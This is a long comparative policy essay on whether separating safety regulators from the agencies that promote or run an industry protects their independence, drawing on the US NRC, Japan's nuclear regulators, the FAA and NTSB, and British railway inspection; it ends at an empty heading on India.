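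On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, by email. Hanson called the dismissal illegal. A year later the Supreme Court removed most of the legal basis for such a complaint. Camacho (2026) reports in *How the NRC lost its independence* that Hanson had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. Annie Caputo, a Republican who had argued for relaxing some safety standards, announced her resignation in July, citing family reasons. People who knew her told Camacho that she had been furious after a White House meeting at which the president's personnel director made it clear that the energy secretary was in charge.

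Much of Camacho's account rests on anonymous officials, and some of it is disputed. Three current officials told him that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, which some proposals would also make a regulator of AI. Two Energy Department officials said that the department's representative at the NRC had not told commissioners how to vote on any particular matter. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, testified that an Energy Department lawyer had expected the NRC to "rubber-stamp" reactors the other departments approved, and that he had refused. Another person familiar with the meeting said the lawyer had only proposed that the two agencies review designs at the same time.

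The new general counsel of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came straight from the Energy Department, and the agency lost more than a tenth of its staff in a year. Draft rules now go to the White House before the public sees them, and if the NRC and the White House disagree, the president decides. This review has sometimes caused delays, despite the president's aim of speed. The commissioners were ready to publish a proposal on fusion machines in May 2025, but it was still at the White House the following February. By July 2026 the average review of an NRC rule took 70 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that favours nuclear power.

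The NRC's budget request for 2027 was about 8% below the previous year's, with 7% fewer posts. At a House subcommittee hearing in April, Commissioner Bradley Crowell called the combination of more work, faster deadlines and fewer people "an unsustainable dynamic" (Nuclear News, *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*, 2026). All five commissioners agreed there that the NRC's independence was critical. Ho Nieh, whom Trump had made chairman in January, later told a conference that ["Independence does not mean isolation"](Acharya).

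### What the NRC had decided by late 2026

The NRC issued approvals quickly in its first year under the order. Its summary of that year (NRC, 2026) lists a construction permit for TerraPower's advanced reactor in Wyoming, approval for the closed Palisades plant to restart and renewed licences for 18 reactors. The agency finished one renewal in under 12 months, a record. It may have cut waste, as the reformers said it could, so these approvals don't prove that the reviews were careless.

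The checks on those approvals changed in the autumn. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports a rule under which hearings on disputed applications start before NRC staff finish their technical review. Most hearings should end within about a year. A second rule lets applicants for commercial licences rely on the Energy Department's or Department of War's earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor (the Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department). The NRC describes this as an additional way to demonstrate a design's safety functions.

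On 12 November the NRC announced a third rule, which narrows the work of the advisory committee that Congress wrote into law after the Fermi 1 dispute. The committee will concentrate on new designs and other significant safety questions. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The investment writer Gayed (2026) calculated in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* that 85 licence renewals would no longer need the committee's review. The public can comment until 17 December.

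The largest changes are still to come. In July the NRC proposed replacing the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable with fixed thresholds. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, asked for the scientific basis of the change and any formal objections from NRC staff. They also asked what evidence would lead the NRC to restore a rule it had dropped.

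The order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for finishing the new rules. The commissioners said in April that they would meet it, but as of 1 September the NRC planned to finish the radiation rule in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Congress may also change the law. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) describes six bills on hearings, independent technical review, staffing and related matters that a House committee approved unanimously in September.

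### Japan's regulator inside the industry ministry

Before 2011, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated reactors from inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. The United States had already given up this arrangement. According to World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over*, a separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office oversaw NISA and set safety policy. On paper, this gave Japan a body outside METI that could correct NISA.

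On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to Fukushima Daiichi, and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an inquiry that held 900 hours of hearings and reported in July 2012. The inquiry described the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), as "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

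The inquiry's summary, the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, states that both NISA and TEPCO knew from 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to prepare, but gave it no specific instructions to do so.

The other warning concerned a long blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside power supply and its own generators. The Nuclear Safety Commission told the utilities that they did not need to plan for one, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. It then asked the utilities to write the justification for this decision.

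The second failure is hard to blame on METI, since the Nuclear Safety Commission was outside that ministry. The inquiry found that NISA's placement made matters worse, but it gave more weight to two other causes. TEPCO resisted new rules that could have interrupted operations and helped opponents in court, and regulators had committed themselves to the claim that the plants were safe. A regulator that has told the public for years that a reactor is safe will find it embarrassing to order changes, whichever ministry it belongs to.

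### A commission under the Environment Ministry

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both bodies in September 2012. Its founding Act makes it an "external organ" of the Environment Ministry and requires its chairman and commissioners to exercise their authority independently, using their own expertise. The prime minister appoints all five members to five-year terms with the Diet's consent, and the environment minister cannot direct their decisions. The NRA is therefore formally independent within a host department. On an organisation chart it is closer to the rest of government than the NRC is, but its members have firmer protection.

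The law also includes a "no-return rule" that bars the NRA's staff from moving to offices that promote nuclear power, although it allowed exceptions for the first five years. Japanese officials normally rotate between posts, so a NISA inspector could expect to return to METI and work for people whose plans he had delayed. The rule mattered from the start because most of the NRA's first staff came from NISA.

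The NRA issued new safety standards in July 2013 and applied them to existing reactors as well as new ones. Utilities had to protect plants against larger earthquakes and tsunamis and prepare for a long loss of power. By the end of 2024, the NRA had approved 17 reactors under these standards, and 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident were running again. Some utilities scrapped old reactors instead of paying for the upgrades, and others waited years for approval. Hokkaido Electric applied to restart its Tomari 3 reactor in July 2013 and did not get approval until July 2025. Local governors and courts also kept reactors closed, so the low number of restarts is only partly due to the NRA's strictness.

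The NRA's decision on Tsuruga 2 is better evidence. The owner, Japan Atomic Power, wanted to restart this reactor on the coast of Fukui prefecture. Japanese rules prohibit important reactor buildings above an active fault, and the NRA's experts could not rule one out. The NRA also interrupted its review after finding that the company had rewritten geological data. In November 2024 the NRA formally refused the application, its first refusal under the 2013 standards. The owner took a heavy loss, and METI lost a reactor it wanted back.

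In February 2023, however, the NRA's commissioners voted four to one for a new system of safety checks that accommodated the government's plan to let some reactors run beyond 60 years. After Fukushima, Japan had limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension to 60. The government wanted to stop counting the years a reactor had spent shut down. NRA staff discussed the change privately with METI officials in 2022, before the commissioners took it up. Under the new system, checks start at 30 years and repeat at least every ten. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it because he saw no new scientific reason for the change and did not think it would improve safety. One of the four who voted in favour complained that an outside timetable had rushed them.

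In the majority's favour, the NRA had said in 2020 that the length of a reactor's life was a question of energy policy and that its own task was to check whether an ageing reactor was safe. The new system also requires more frequent checks. But the law that the Diet passed in May 2023 gave a power back to METI, the promoting ministry, without changing the NRA's placement. METI decides whether a reactor may run past 40 years, provided that the reactor passes the NRA's checks.

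### How much placement explains

The United States since 2025 offers the clearer comparison because the NRC has stayed outside the Energy Department, where it was when it turned down Oklo in 2022. Over that period, the president has become more willing to dismiss commissioners, and the review of draft rules, the wording of the NRC's mission and the number of staff have also changed. If Camacho's sources are right about the Energy Department's influence, separate placement gives a regulator little protection after such changes.

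Japan's experience is more favourable to separation, but harder to interpret. NISA would probably not have issued the Tsuruga 2 refusal. But the 2012 reform changed the regulator's placement, legal protection and career rules together, so the NRA might have been equally strict if it had been attached to METI with the same protections. The weaker decision in 2023 also came more than a decade after the accident, when fuel prices were high and attention had moved to energy supply, which is consistent with strictness depending mainly on public attention.

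Meltdowns are too rare in either country to tell whether separation prevents accidents. Three Mile Island happened four years after the United States separated regulation from promotion, and the country has had no meltdown at a commercial reactor since. Japan has run only a small part of its old reactor fleet since 2012, which lowers the risk regardless of who inspects the reactors.

The two countries also differ on who may move between regulator and promoter. Japan restricts moves from the NRA to offices that promote nuclear power, but not moves the other way, and former METI officials have held senior posts on the NRA's staff. A rule like Japan's would therefore not have stopped the NRC from hiring its general counsel from the Energy Department.

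## The FAA's two goals and the independent accident investigator

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission to separate nuclear safety from promotion, but it made a smaller change in aviation. In 1996 it rewrote the legal aims of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and oversees airlines. The agency stayed in the Department of Transportation and kept its tasks, so its later record is a fair test of what changing a mandate can do on its own.

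The FAA also has an infrastructure goal, because it both runs and regulates the air traffic control system. Its main official critic is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules.

### From standalone agency to part of a department

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 created a standalone Federal Aviation Agency with a dual mandate. As Lunken explains in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, the agency had to regulate air commerce to promote both its development and its safety, and to encourage civil aviation. In 1967 it became the Federal Aviation Administration, part of the new Department of Transportation. Its head now answered to a secretary responsible for every form of transport, but Congress kept both of the agency's goals.

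Pursuing one goal often serves the other, since people avoid airlines that crash. The goals conflict when a safety measure costs money now and the accident it might prevent is years away.

### ValuJet 592

ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, began flying in 1993 with two aircraft and had about fifty by early 1996. FAA staff grew worried about its safety record. An internal memo in February 1996 suggested recertifying the airline, but the FAA chose to review it while it kept flying.

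On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire probably came from oxygen generators in the cargo hold, according to the FAA's *A Historical Perspective*. The FAA stepped up its inspections, found serious faults in the airline's maintenance and its control of contractors, and shut it down on 17 June. ValuJet got its certificate back in late August. The FAA also announced that it would hire 130 more hazardous-materials inspectors and legal staff.

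The FAA's mandate and powers had not changed, but by looking harder it found enough in just over five weeks to ground the airline. Critics nevertheless blamed the agency's duty to promote aviation, and Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to reconsider it.

### What the 1996 Act changed

Congress passed the U.S. Congress' *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* (1996) that October. Section 401, headed "Elimination of dual mandate", made these changes:

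| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order of priority | None stated | "safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| Aim of regulating air commerce | To promote "its development and safety" | To promote its safety |
| Civil aeronautics | "promoting, encouraging, and developing" it | Encouraging and developing it, "including new aviation technology" |
| The administrator's own duty | To encourage civil aeronautics and air commerce | To encourage civil aeronautics and the safety of air commerce |

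The text changed less than its heading suggested. The FAA still had to encourage and develop civil aeronautics, and Congress had expanded that task to include new technology. The title of the section on the administrator's duty still contained the word "Promotion."

The House had wanted to remove the promotional language from the administrator's duty as well, but the negotiators who reconciled the House and Senate bills took the Senate's version, which only added safety. In their conference report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996), they wrote that they did not intend to require "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions". They wanted the provision to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict between promotion and safety.

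Critics are therefore right that Congress said it did not want to change the FAA's practice. The new wording still applies, and an administrator could cite it when refusing an airline's request. But Congress told the agency that it could carry on as before.

The Senate's bill also proposed a larger change, which would have kept the FAA in the department but let the administrator issue final rules without the department's approval. The final law gave the administrator more authority but still required the secretary's approval for the most significant rules.

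### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

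Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. American law allows the FAA to delegate such work, and since 2009 Boeing had chosen and managed the employees who did it. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw these roughly 1,500 employees. By late 2016, the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, which set out how the company would show that the design met the rules.

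An 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development and that key FAA officials did not know. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived possible undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their specialists, who wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart.

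The committee's most damaging evidence is that the FAA let the MAX keep flying between the two crashes while Boeing worked on the software. The agency had already warned pilots when its analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

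However, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA should keep and improve it.

Congress kept delegation too, but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems like MCAS. The Act also bars the FAA from rewarding its staff for meeting certification deadlines, which is close to the fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

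### Wording, resources or delegation

The promotional wording in the FAA's mandate is a weak explanation for what went wrong with the MAX, because safety had been the agency's highest legal priority for two decades. Congress had also given the FAA more specific instructions to move faster. A law signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash required it to make full use of delegation to companies like Boeing unless it had a safety or public-interest reason not to. A general statement of priorities gives officials little help in resisting such a detailed instruction.

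Resources mattered more. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. An office of 45 people could not follow every change to a new airliner. But more engineers would not have helped if managers had overruled the new hires too.

Delegation best explains why the FAA misunderstood MCAS when it certified the aircraft, since the people who knew most about the software worked for Boeing. It cannot explain why the FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, because by then the agency had its own estimate of the danger. That decision looks more like reluctance to act against a major manufacturer, though FAA officials could also have believed that the warning to pilots would be enough.

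The FAA was much firmer in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. It capped Boeing's production of the aircraft at 38 a month and did not raise the cap until October 2025. This directly restricted the industry's growth, even though the FAA had the same mandate and was in the same department as before. The 2020 reforms may have helped, but the FAA's behaviour after ValuJet and the panel blowout is also what we would expect if political and public attention matters more than placement.

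### The promotional duty in space

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, for which it still has an explicit dual mandate, as the Reason Foundation notes in *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict*. The law requires the Transportation Secretary, who has delegated the task to the FAA, to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches and also to protect the public. Congress has largely barred the FAA until 2028 from regulating spacecraft passenger safety, to give the industry time to develop.

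The conflict affected other aircraft in January 2025, when a SpaceX Starship broke up and dropped debris near the Turks and Caicos Islands, forcing FAA controllers to divert airliners. In late February, before the investigation was complete, the FAA said SpaceX had met its safety requirements and cleared the launch of the next Starship, which also broke up.

Policy since then has favoured promotion. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set a goal of substantially more launches by 2030. In it, he told the Transportation Department to speed up licensing and create a post in the secretary's office to advise on deregulating the industry.

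### Running and regulating air traffic control

The FAA's conflict between regulating safety and running air traffic services is larger than its conflict between regulating safety and promoting aviation, at least by number of staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025), more than 31,000 of the FAA's roughly 45,000 employees provide air traffic services, while about 8,000 regulate safety. The air traffic staff belong to the Air Traffic Organization, which has its own management and performance goals.

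Controllers can handle more flights by letting aircraft fly closer together. Delays appear in daily figures and annoy passengers and members of Congress, while collisions are very rare. This is the kind of imbalance that causes problems in the multitask model. The FAA responded by separating the tasks internally. In 2004 it created an office to oversee the Air Traffic Organization, but both still report to the same administrator.

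The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues that the FAA is easier on itself than on others. After a Colgan Air crash in 2009, the FAA rewrote its rules on pilot fatigue, but it made no similar effort for its own controllers after an earlier Comair crash raised questions about their fatigue. When a Northwest flight overshot Minneapolis in 2009, the FAA quickly suspended the pilots. The think tank found no record of action against the controllers, who took over an hour to alert the military when they were required to do so within ten minutes. However, the Reason Foundation advocates separating air traffic control from safety regulation, and the FAA did lengthen controllers' rest periods in 2011 and 2024.

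The aviation researchers Clinton Oster and John Strong, whom the think tank quotes, make a more general argument for a split. They accept that choosing between safety and capacity would be just as difficult, but two organisations would have to argue about it where outsiders could see. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, has recommended separation since 2001, and about 100 countries now get air traffic control from a self-funded provider.

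American attempts to move air traffic control out of the FAA have failed repeatedly. The Clinton administration proposed a government corporation in 1994, and a House committee later approved two bills for a non-profit one, but owners of private and business aircraft opposed them because they expected to pay more and to lose services at small airports. Ryan (2026) writes in *ATC Privatization, Again?* that there is little direct evidence that privatisation itself improves safety. Canada, Britain and New Zealand have good safety records, but so did the United States for many years, and better equipment and training helped everywhere. Providers funded by fees can also run short of money when traffic falls.

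Most of these objections concern private ownership and fees, which American proposals have usually combined with separation. A government could separate the operator but keep it publicly owned, as New Zealand did.

In November 2026, an overloaded router led to a nationwide halt to flights. Poole (2026), in *Ground stop shows why air traffic control should be run as a public utility*, renewed his call to take air traffic control out of the FAA. The administration instead sought $50 billion to modernise the system, according to PBS News' *What's in Trump's $50 billion air traffic control overhaul plan* (2026). The router failure raises questions about investment and management, but it is weak evidence on whether the FAA can regulate itself.

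### The Washington collision

The collision near Washington in January 2025 is much better evidence. An Army helicopter hit an airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. AVweb reported that the probable cause began with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and its failure to review that route.

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gives the Board's full analysis. A helicopter at the route's 200-foot ceiling could pass about 75 feet below a landing jet. In radar data from 2018 onwards, helicopters on two nearby routes came within 500 feet of aeroplanes 348 times. An FAA system flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near collision.

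Local controllers proposed moving or removing the route after a near miss in 2013, and they later asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used that word only for hazards on the ground. Controllers were also under pressure to handle more traffic, and managers often resisted proposals to reduce the rate of arrivals. Some employees feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one would not talk to investigators until she had retired.

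These findings support the case for separation. The FAA designed the route, ran the tower, held the data and decided whether the data showed a hazard. An outside regulator might have asked why nobody could produce the annual route reviews that the FAA's own orders required.

The Board asked for an independent review of the Air Traffic Organization's safety culture and an audit by the department's inspector general, but it did not recommend splitting the FAA. The Army also missed the danger, although it had no role in regulating civil aviation. It had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, and its pilots rarely filed safety reports. To do better, an outside regulator would have needed access to the FAA's data and enough staff time to study it. The FAA is moving towards more integration, with a single safety management system for the whole agency.

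### An investigator outside the department

The NTSB began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, alongside the FAA. It could reach its own conclusions but depended on the department for money and administrative support, even when it criticised the FAA.

The Board could do little if the FAA disagreed, as happened with the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972, a badly latched cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The Board asked the FAA to require design changes, but the FAA's head settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. In March 1974, a door blew off another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

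Congress made the Board a separate agency through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. It reasoned that the Board had to judge the work of other agencies and might have to blame them, which it could do properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" from them. The Act let the Board send its own budget request to Congress and required the Transportation Secretary to answer each of the Board's recommendations within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal.

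Separation did not give the Board the power to order anything, so a new DC-10 case could have ended the same way. But lacking this power has advantages. The Board has no rules to defend when it investigates an accident, and it doesn't need an airline's goodwill to keep traffic moving. It can also recommend what it thinks is safest without first showing that the benefits exceed the costs, which the FAA generally has to do for a major rule.

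A drawback of this freedom is that some of the Board's recommendations may do harm. The Board long urged the FAA to require a separate seat and restraint for every infant. The FAA refused in 2005 because it expected the extra fare to push some families into cars, where more people would die. A body responsible only for accidents can miss this kind of effect, as critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also argue.

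Other FAA refusals look much worse. In 1988, after a fire on an American Airlines flight, the Board asked for fire detection and suppression in the type of cargo hold that later burned on ValuJet 592. The FAA decided in 1993 that the cost was too high, then required the equipment in 1998, two years after the ValuJet crash. In November 2024 it declined the Board's request to make air-tour operators carry receivers for ADS-B, a system that lets aircraft broadcast and receive their positions. That rule would not have covered the airliner that crashed in Washington two months later, but the Board's simulation showed that a receiver could have warned its crew 59 seconds before the collision, compared with about 20 seconds from the system on board.

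The Board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967. Of those it has closed, it counts a little over 80% as adopted, which is a high rate for a body that can only persuade. However, the rate gives a change to a training manual the same weight as new equipment for every airliner, and it includes a recommendation even if the FAA took ten years and acted only after another crash. The FAA's best-known refusals are the ones that were followed by deaths, so they don't show how often the FAA was right to refuse.

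The Board's independence has become less secure. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, although the law allows dismissal only for cause. If *Trump v. Slaughter* left investigative bodies any protection from dismissal, the Board is an obvious candidate for it, but its claim could be weaker because it also decides pilots' appeals against FAA penalties.

When the FAA will not act, the Board can go to Congress. It made 50 recommendations after the Washington collision, 33 of them to the FAA (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). In July 2026 it was still pressing the House and Senate to reconcile their competing bills (Ryan, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, 2026). Four committees announced a deal on 7 December, nearly two years after the collision (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan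 ROTOR ACT*, 2026), but Congress had not yet voted on the bill at that point. The bill would require ADS-B receivers by 2031 and reviews of helicopter routes (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). It would cover both military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace (Scripps News, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026).

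## Railway inspectors and track owners in Britain and India

Congress changed the FAA's mandate without moving the agency, whereas Britain moved its railway inspectors to a new parent body in 1990 and again in 2006 but had them enforce much the same law. India placed its inspectors under the ministry responsible for aviation so that they would not answer to the people who run the trains.

### From the transport ministry to the Health and Safety Executive

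The Railway Inspectorate began in 1840 under the Board of Trade and later moved to the transport ministry. By the 1980s that ministry also financed British Rail, the state company that owned the track and ran the trains. In 1987 a fire at King's Cross underground station killed 31 people. The public inquiry criticised the inspectors for dealing too informally with London Underground and using their powers too little. A year later, a collision at Clapham Junction killed 35.

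In 1990 the government moved the inspectorate to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most workplace risks in Britain. The argument was that inspectors should be independent of the department that paid for the railway and work alongside specialists from other dangerous industries. Their main legal powers stayed the same, because the Health and Safety at Work Act had covered railways since 1974, according to HSE's *The Department for Transport's (DfT) Rail Review* (2004). The Act lets inspectors order improvements, stop a dangerous activity at once or prosecute.

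### A track owner that set the standards

In 1994 the government began to break up British Rail. It transferred track, signals and most stations to a new company, Railtrack, which it soon sold to investors, while separate companies ran the trains. Railtrack's own Safety and Standards Directorate wrote the common safety standards for all of them. Railtrack also reviewed each train company's safety case, the document in which a company explains how it will control its risks, while the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reviewed only Railtrack's.

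Railtrack therefore had a conflict of interest much like the FAA's over air traffic control. It earned money when trains ran, and a stricter standard for signals could raise its costs. The train companies had to follow its standards but could not easily hold Railtrack to them.

### The Ladbroke Grove crash

On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains service leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit an incoming express almost head-on. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 400. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years.

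Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge who had led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, investigated. The Independent reported that he found "a lamentable failure" by Railtrack to respond to earlier incidents. Several groups inside the company dealt with similar problems, which caused confusion, and its staff did not realise how much badly designed track and signals could contribute to a driver's mistake. Cullen also criticised Thames Trains, which had removed the emergency hammers from its carriages.

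The inspectors had also done badly. They had been outside the transport ministry for nine years and could have ordered Railtrack to act on the signal. HSE's leadership told the inquiry that the inspectorate had lacked staff, had not pursued problems vigorously enough and had trusted the companies too much. The 1990 move had put the inspectors in a more independent body, but they were still failing in some of the ways the King's Cross inquiry had criticised.

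### Cullen's division of the work

Cullen published the second part of his report in September 2001. Ministers immediately accepted all 74 of its recommendations, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. Cullen wanted separate bodies to set standards, enforce the law and investigate accidents.

| Task | Before the crash | Cullen's recommendation | What the government and industry did |
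|---|---|---|---|
| Setting industry standards | Railtrack | A body independent of Railtrack | Rail Safety and Standards Board, 2003 |
| Enforcing safety law | Railway Inspectorate, in HSE | Keep it in HSE | Moved it to the economic regulator, 2006 |
| Investigating accidents | Mainly the inspectorate and the companies | A separate investigation branch | Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2005 |

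The standards staff left Railtrack in two steps. Maxwell, who joined them soon after the crash, recalls that they first became a separate organisation called Railway Safety and then the Rail Safety and Standards Board. Turner (2024), of the rail regulator, calls the result a three-way approach to safety.

The investigation branch is part of the Department for Transport, whereas the US National Transportation Safety Board has been outside the US transport department since 1974. Cullen accepted placing the branch inside the department because the department's existing branches for air and marine accidents had good reputations. The railway branch looks for causes, not blame, and can investigate near misses.

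### The move to the economic regulator

In July 2004, less than three years after accepting Cullen's advice, the government decided to move the inspectorate from HSE to the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR), which decided how much income the track owner needed. Railtrack had collapsed by then, and Network Rail, a company without shareholders, owned the track.

The transport secretary, Alistair Darling (2004), told the House of Commons that the government wanted a simpler system and a regulator with "a very clear railway focus". He stressed that ORR was independent of both ministers and the industry, and said that controlling costs was essential. In a letter that HSE published, he wrote that a body with a broader remit would help achieve "proportionate, risk-based" safety decisions.

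Many in the industry and Parliament agreed. The Labour MP Graham Stringer (2004), in *Independent Safety Rail Regulator (No. 2)*, blamed HSE for wasting hundreds of millions of pounds on "gold plated standards". He also said HSE's own former director of rail safety thought HSE should give up the job. Railway Gazette argued that the inspectorate had lost expertise while at HSE and a rush to prosecute after every accident had raised costs. Network Rail's *A Key Milestone to a New Railway* (2004) welcomed a single regulator for safety, performance and cost. The Conservative and Liberal Democrat spokesmen also supported the transfer.

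Bill Callaghan, who chaired the commission that oversaw HSE, told The Independent that ministers were giving in to companies that seemed to want lower standards to save money. A critic quoted in Railfuture's *Goodbye SRA* said the safety regulator should be "visibly independent" of both the economic regulator and the industry, especially with so much public money involved.

This objection is stronger than it may look, because an economic regulator can have a conflict of interest without promoting railways. Suppose an inspector thinks Network Rail should repair forty bridges this year, and ORR's economists think it can afford only twenty-five. If the inspector works for HSE, the two regulators have to settle the matter between them, and outsiders may hear about it. If the inspector also works for ORR, its board can settle it privately. But that board can also allow Network Rail the money for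 all forty, which HSE could not do.

Darling told Callaghan that the move did not stem from criticism of HSE and that he expected no significant change in enforcement. Some supporters of the move had wanted a change, since they thought HSE was too strict. The Railways Act 2005 gave Callaghan part of the separation he had asked for. It gave ORR its own safety duties and did not apply ORR's general economic duties to its safety functions, so the inspectors did not acquire a dual mandate. The inspectors moved to ORR in April 2006.

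### What the accident record shows

Fatal crashes became much rarer after the second move than after the first.

| Period | Host of the inspectorate | Deadliest main-line train accidents, with deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1990 | Transport ministry | Clapham Junction 35, Polmont 13, Taunton 12 |
| 1991–March 2006 | HSE | Ladbroke Grove 31, Great Heck 10, Southall 7, Potters Bar 7, Ufton Nervet 7 |
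| April 2006–2024 | ORR | Carmont 3, Grayrigg 1, Talerddig 1 |

These figures don't establish that ORR was the best host. A few rare accidents dominate each period, and two of the worst under HSE began when a car ended up on the line, which better railway inspection could have done little to prevent. The table also leaves out trams, which ORR inspects too, so it omits the 2016 Croydon accident, in which a tram overturned and killed seven people. HSE said in 2004 that the main safety indicators had improved steadily since 1990, though it was defending its own record at the time.

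New equipment better explains part of the improvement. Automatic Train Protection, which can stop a train before it passes a red signal, could have prevented both Ladbroke Grove and the Southall crash two years earlier, according to RAIL's *The legacy of Ladbroke Grove*. Ministers had accepted in the 1990s that fitting it across the network would cost too much for the lives it would save. The industry instead installed a cheaper system, which brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. It was in place at thousands of signals by the end of 2003, when the inspectorate was still part of HSE.

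Drivers still pass signals at red about 300 times a year, RAIL reports, but nobody died as a result in the 25 years after Ladbroke Grove. The mistakes have continued, which suggests that the equipment accounts for much of the improvement. Train companies also replaced old carriages that crumpled easily in a crash. The inquiries after Ladbroke Grove made 200 recommendations, 28 of them on train protection, according to ORR. The regulator's placement was therefore only one of many things that changed.

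ORR's decisions are better evidence than accidents of whether it went easy on the industry. It prosecuted Network Rail over the Grayrigg derailment of 2007, and a court fined the company £4 million. It also refused to let West Coast Railways, which runs the steam train seen in the *Harry Potter* films, keep using carriages without central door locks. The company said new locks would cost millions and threaten a popular tourist service, but it lost in the High Court in December 2023. Callaghan's worst fears do not seem to have come true in these cases, but the cases don't show how many disputes ORR's board settled in private.

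### Great British Railways

The government is now putting the track and most passenger trains back into one public body, Great British Railways, which the Department for Transport's *Railways Bill* would create. The bill entered the House of Commons in November 2025 and the House of Lords in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Railways Bill veterans and service personnel amendment* (2026) shows that ministers were still amending it that November.

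The Office of Rail and Road, as ORR is now called, says in a briefing that the bill does not directly change its role in health and safety (ORR, 2026). But ORR would lose much of its other power over the track owner. Great British Railways would decide which trains may use the network and set the charges for using it, and ORR would hear appeals. The transport secretary would do more to hold the new body to account, and ORR would become an expert adviser. The UK Parliament's *Railways Bill* has clauses that give ministers and ORR a separate safety duty and let the secretary give Great British Railways directions and guidance.

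This weakens one of Darling's arguments for the 2006 move, that inspectors would benefit from belonging to a body with wide responsibilities for the industry. Inspectors would still have the power to stop unsafe work, but they would be using it against an organisation whose timetable and budget matter directly to the minister their colleagues advise. A fine would mostly move public money from one account to another.

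The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) is assessing train companies' safety management systems as the companies pass into public ownership, and it will also examine how Great British Railways develops its own. If ORR refused approval or demanded expensive changes at that stage, that would be a stronger test of its inspectors' independence than the wording of the bill.

### India's inspectors in the aviation ministry

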